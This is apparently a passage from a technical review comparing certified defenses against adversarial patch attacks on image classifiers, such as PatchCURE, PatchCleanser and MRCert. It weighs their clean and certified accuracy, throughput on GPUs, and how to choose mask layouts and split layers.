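| 14 × 1 strips | 42.9% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 16.3% | 46.8% | – | 61.6% | 66% | 75% |

The last two columns show certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy. With 14 × 2 strips, the defense certifies 56% of the images it labels correctly at ℓ = 12 and 58% at ℓ = 0. At both settings, two masks can hide four of the seven strips, and unrestricted layers can't recover what the masks removed.

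Small groups are still worthwhile only with an early split. At ℓ = 12, their smaller masks help certification, but each feature draws on a smaller part of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. The two effects nearly cancel, so certified accuracy differs by less than three points between 2 × 2 blocks and 14 × 2 strips. Moving the split to ℓ = 0 raises certified accuracy by 14.8 points with the blocks, four times as much as with the strips.

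The 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 6 look like a good compromise. They certify almost as many images as at ℓ = 0, and their clean accuracy is 81.4%, about one point lower than at ℓ = 0. Zhou and colleagues did not report the speed of this setting, but the formula for PatchCURE's compute gives an estimate. If the later layers run 16 times per image, as they appear to at ℓ = 0, the total is (6 + 16 × 6)/12 = 8.5 passes, or about 16 images per second on the A4000. That is twice as fast as at ℓ = 0 and somewhat faster than fast PatchCleanser, which certifies 1.7 percentage points more images.

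### A selection procedure

A later split is always faster, but an earlier split gives higher accuracy, so the designer should choose the smallest split layer ℓ that is fast enough. Xiang and colleagues suggest setting the split layer "to the largest value that meets the computation efficiency requirement", which, taken literally, always selects the last layer.

They also suggest the smallest receptive field that still gives acceptable clean accuracy. At ℓ = 12 and with a minimum clean accuracy of 70%, this rule would select 2 × 2 blocks, although 14 × 1 strips are better on all three measures against a 32-pixel patch. Comparing complete settings avoids both problems:

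1. Fix the largest patch the defense has to withstand, in pixels, and use accuracy figures for that size.
2. Set the time limit. Decide whether images arrive singly or in batches, and whether the limit must also hold during an attack.
3. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.
4. Remove every setting that fails one of these requirements.
5. From the rest, choose the one with the highest certified accuracy, then measure it on the actual hardware and images.

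The clean accuracy requirement often matters more than the time limit. For any speed between 60 and 180 images per second, 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 12 have the highest certified accuracy in the table, 47.1%. The 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 9, 10 or 11 certify slightly fewer images and are much slower, but their clean accuracy is 79% to 80%, compared with 76.3% for the 14 × 1 strips.

### A system that needs 50 images per second

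Suppose a system has to label 50 images per second on an A4000, with at least 80% clean accuracy, against a 32-pixel patch. Two settings in the table qualify, ViT-B split at ℓ = 9 and ViT-L split after its last layer. Both use 14 × 2 strips and run at about 58 images per second.

Xiang and colleagues favour ViT-B because it needs 516 MB of graphics memory instead of 1,203 MB. But ViT-L's certified accuracy is one point higher, and its speed should be much steadier under attack because its masks act after all the transformer layers, so extra masked predictions take almost no time. With ViT-B at ℓ = 9, a patch that changes the label under even one mask forces at least 12 runs of the last three layers, which brings the total to at least 3.75 forward passes. Throughput would drop to about 43 images per second while the patch stays in view, and to about 17 in the worst case.

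A live camera delivers images one at a time, so the designer must also consider how long a single image takes. The ViT-B setting takes 21.1 milliseconds per image, or 47 images per second, which is slightly below the target. At ℓ = 10 it takes 16.5 milliseconds, but clean accuracy is 79.8%. Xiang and colleagues did not publish a single-image time for ViT-L, so the designer would have to measure it before choosing.

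If 76% clean accuracy is enough, the choice is easier, because the 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 12 certify 47.1% of images at 182 images per second, more than three times the required speed. Splitting the same strips at ℓ = 11 instead would use some of the spare time and run at an estimated 70 to 75 images per second. Nobody seems to have published accuracy figures for that setting, but they would probably lie between those for ℓ = 12 and ℓ = 6, with certified accuracy between 47.1% and 53.4%.

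### A system with no time limit

A company that sorts stored photographs may be able to wait for the results. If so, the robust PatchCleanser setting and PatchCURE with 2 × 2 blocks at ℓ = 0 are practically equivalent, with the same clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 61.1% and 61.6%, respectively. Both can use the company's existing classifier, because neither requires restricting any layer.

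Running time matters even when there is no time limit. At 2 images per second, one A4000 would take almost six days to process a million photographs. Fast PatchCleanser would take 22 hours, and the undefended model about an hour and a half.

A designer with time to spare can also improve the network. Training with Greedy Cutout, which searches for the most damaging masks, adds no time in deployment. A larger network may also help. With 14 × 2 strips split after the last layer, replacing ViT-B with ViT-L raised certified accuracy from 44.2% to 47.7%. Xiang and colleagues did not test ViT-L with masks on the input image, where the gain could differ.

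### Larger patches change the ranking

The choice between strips and blocks depends heavily on the patch size. The following table shows the largest share of the image, or of its features, that two masks can hide when the designer plans for a given patch. It follows from the covering rules for each layout:

| Patch side (pixels) | Patch area | 14 × 2 strips | 14 × 1 strips | 2 × 2 blocks | PatchCleanser, 36 masks |
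|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 57% | 29% | 16% | 10% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 57% | 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 48 | 4.6% | 86% | 57% | 37% | 24% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 86% | 71% | 37% | 32% |
| 96 | 18.4% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 54% |

The 14 × 2 strips are competitive only near the standard 32-pixel patch size. They gain nothing from a smaller patch, because the masks stay the same. Against a 48-pixel patch, the model must recognise the object from a single strip 32 pixels wide.

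Certified accuracy with the 14 × 1 strips does improve when the patch is smaller. With the split at ℓ = 6, Zhou and colleagues measured 63.5% certified accuracy against a 16-pixel patch, ten points higher than against a 32-pixel patch, while clean accuracy barely changed.

For larger patches, blocks become the better fast option because two block masks hide much less of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested patches up to 192 pixels wide but show the results only in a plot, so the exact patch size at which blocks overtake 14 × 1 strips is unknown. A designer planning for patches 48 pixels or wider should test 2 × 2 blocks at ℓ = 12, even though they look like a poor choice in the main table. They run at 158 images per second, but their clean accuracy is only 71.3%.

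### The ranking also depends on the images

Xiang and colleagues ran 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 6 on three other datasets, enlarging the images to 224 × 224 and keeping the 2% patch:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 70.3% | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.2% | 40.2% | 33.5 |
| Street View House Numbers | 95.7% | 33.8% | 39.8 |

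The house numbers are easy to classify but hard to certify with strips. Two masks side by side can hide a full-height band 128 pixels wide in the middle of the image, which may include the entire digit. PatchCleanser certified 65.3% on this dataset with its smaller square masks, even with a weaker ResNet. Traffic signs also have their key symbol in the centre, so strips could be a poor choice for them.

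Speed varies across datasets because the number of second rounds differs, while the network and masks stay the same. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to what we would expect if almost every image stopped after the first round.

Part of the ImageNet ranking is also reversed on CIFAR-10, where ECViT certifies 76.4% of images, more than 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 12 (67.6%) or ℓ = 6. Narrower strips certify more than ECViT. Zhou and colleagues report 80.9% for 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 6, about the same as the 80.5% that Xiang and colleagues report for 2 × 2 blocks at ℓ = 3. The blocks process 5.0 images per second, compared with 3.8 for PatchCleanser, which certifies 86.5%. Restricting just three layers with blocks therefore lowers certified accuracy by six points and increases speed by about a third.

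### Errors to look for in published comparisons

Operation counts are a poor substitute for measured time. An undefended ResNet-50 needs less than a quarter of ViT-B's operations but takes 11.8 milliseconds to process a single image, compared with 7.5 for ViT-B. Fast Smoothed ViT needs fewer operations than PatchCURE with 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 6 but takes more than five times as long. Xiang and colleagues note that an algorithm that must run its steps in sequence can be slower than one with more operations that run in parallel.

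The slowdown also depends on the batch size. The undefended ViT-B processes 113 images per second at batch size one and 191 at batch size four, because small batches leave part of the graphics card idle. PatchCleanser only goes from 2.0 to 2.1 images per second, because its masked copies already fill the card. It is therefore 57 times slower than the undefended model at batch size one and 91 times slower at batch size four.

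Timings sometimes disagree even within the PatchCURE paper. In the latency table, PatchCURE with 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 12 takes 37% longer than ViT-B to process a single image, but in the batch-size test its single-image throughput is only 2% lower. PatchGuard runs at 177.4 images per second in one table and 162.9 in another. Differences of less than about 10% are therefore too small to decide between two settings.

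All these speeds are averages over clean images, so they include the slow images that need a second round. A median may not reflect those images. *PatchDEMUX* reports median times and warns that the worst cases take much longer than typical ones. These averages and medians don't measure speed under attack, and neither do pass counts for certification, such as the 666 per traffic sign that Saxena and colleagues report.

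Accuracy figures are comparable only if the networks had similar training. The original PatchCleanser results for a vision transformer are 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy. In the PatchCURE comparison they are 82.5% and 61.1%, because Xiang and colleagues left out ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset used to pretrain the original model. Comparing defenses across these two training setups can create or hide a difference of about one point.

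Some rows in the main table take speed and accuracy from different implementations. ECViT, ViP and BagCert had no public code and weights, so Xiang and colleagues wrote their own versions to measure speed and copied the accuracies from the original papers. Their versions may be less optimised than the originals, as the disagreement over token dropping in ViP illustrates. Xiang and colleagues ran the published code for PatchCleanser, PatchGuard, Smoothed ViT, column smoothing and Clipped BagNet.

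Small accuracy differences, such as the 0.3 points between ℓ = 6 and ℓ = 3, could easily be noise. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of a certified accuracy near 50% is about 0.2 points, before counting variation between training runs. The paper also gives two values for ViT-B at ℓ = 9, 46.7% and 46.2%.

### MRCert and certificates for live images

PatchCURE is still the main masking baseline in October 2026, in Zhou and colleagues' MRCert paper. MRCert has a different goal from the other defenses. It tries to attach a certificate to each incoming image, even if that image already contains a patch. It chooses a label as follows:

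1. If the unmasked image and every pair of masks give the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are on the image. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same with any two further masks, and return that label.
4. If all of this fails, return the label of the unmasked image.

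The certificate requires one more mask. If the algorithm stops at step 1, every combination of three masks must also give the returned label. If it stops at step 2, there must be some mask whose label stays the same when any three further masks are added. Images that reach step 3 or 4 get no certificate.

To see why this works, suppose an attacked image is certified with label A through mask M. The clean image differs from it only inside the patch, which some mask K covers, so the two images are identical under K. The model therefore gives the clean image label A when M and K are applied, alone or with up to two more masks. Whichever step labels the clean image, its label must stay the same when M and K are added, so it must also be A.

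A certificate thus proves that the patch did not change the answer, provided the image contains at most one patch of the planned size. The answer can still be wrong if the defense would also have mislabelled the clean image. Column voting can give the same kind of proof from its vote margin, and Zhou and colleagues compare MRCert with a voting defense from their earlier *CrossCert* work. The results are for ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The last two rows come from an attack on 500 images that fooled the undefended model on all of them:

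| Measure | Column voting | PatchCURE | MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.4% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| Certified accuracy on clean images | 41.2% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| Clean images whose every patched version would get a certificate | 12.1% | impossible | 15.6% |
| Attacked images labelled correctly | – | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Attacked images labelled correctly with a certificate | – | 0% | 24.8% |

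MRCert matches PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 14 points lower because its test requires the right label under three masks instead of two. It also labels fewer attacked images correctly. In return, about a quarter of the attacked images receive a correct label with a proof. This could be useful where people can review the remaining images, but it doesn't justify the lost accuracy in a system that must act on every label.

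### What MRCert costs to run

Zhou and colleagues report that certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours, or about 2.4 seconds per image, on one RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. They describe this as similar to the 38 to 41 hours in earlier papers. They do not report inference speed.

The number of mask combinations gives an estimate. Their setting has 12 masks and splits the network at ℓ = 6, so each run of the later layers takes half a pass:

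| Task | Runs of the later layers | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Label a clean image at step 1 | 79 | 40 |
| Certify that image | 299 | 150 |
| Try every combination of up to four masks | 794 | 398 |

PatchCURE with the same masks takes an estimated 8.5 passes. On the A4000, MRCert would process roughly four clean images per second without certificates and one per second with them. An attacked image would take up to about three seconds.

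A different choice of groups might work much better than 14 × 1 strips. Four masks over 2 × 2 blocks hide only 33% of the features, compared with 86% for 14 × 1 strips. Zhou and colleagues used the 14 × 1 strips because they believed that the other shapes would leave nothing visible under four masks, which is true of 14 × 2 strips but not of 2 × 2 blocks. Xiang and colleagues had already certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches using 2 × 2 blocks at ℓ = 12.

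Zhou and colleagues point out that this two-patch test is equivalent to the one a clean image must pass for all its patched versions to be certified. MRCert with 2 × 2 blocks should therefore reach about 35% on that measure, more than twice its published 15.6%. Trying all 66,711 combinations of up to four masks would take only about as many operations as three extra forward passes, because only a single small layer runs for each combination. The main drawback would be a clean accuracy of about 72%. No test of this version has been published, and its actual speed would depend on how efficiently a program can run so many small steps.

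### Newer models and hardware

There appear to be no published throughput figures from 2025 or 2026 for a certified single-label masking defense on newer models or graphics cards. The closest are the 2025 *PatchDEMUX* timings for a vision transformer on 384 × 384 images. With 36 masks and only one class to decide, the defense took 47 times as long as the undefended model.

Earlier measurements gave similar ratios. PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 40 times as long as its undefended model in the original paper and 61 times as long in the PatchCURE latency test. The ratio is therefore a better starting point than images per second for estimating speed on a new GPU. A designer can time the undefended model on that GPU, multiply by 40 to 60 to estimate the time for PatchCleanser with 36 masks, and then check the estimate with a real run.

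Less is known about small embedded computers. Xiang and colleagues leave them to future work and suggest combining PatchCURE with methods that compress the network. *PatchBlock* (2026) tested a patch defense on two such boards, the Jetson Orin and Orin Nano, but the defense cleans the image before classification and has no certificate. Its best accuracy under attack, 77.9% for a vision transformer on a laptop, is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so it cannot be compared with the certified figures above.
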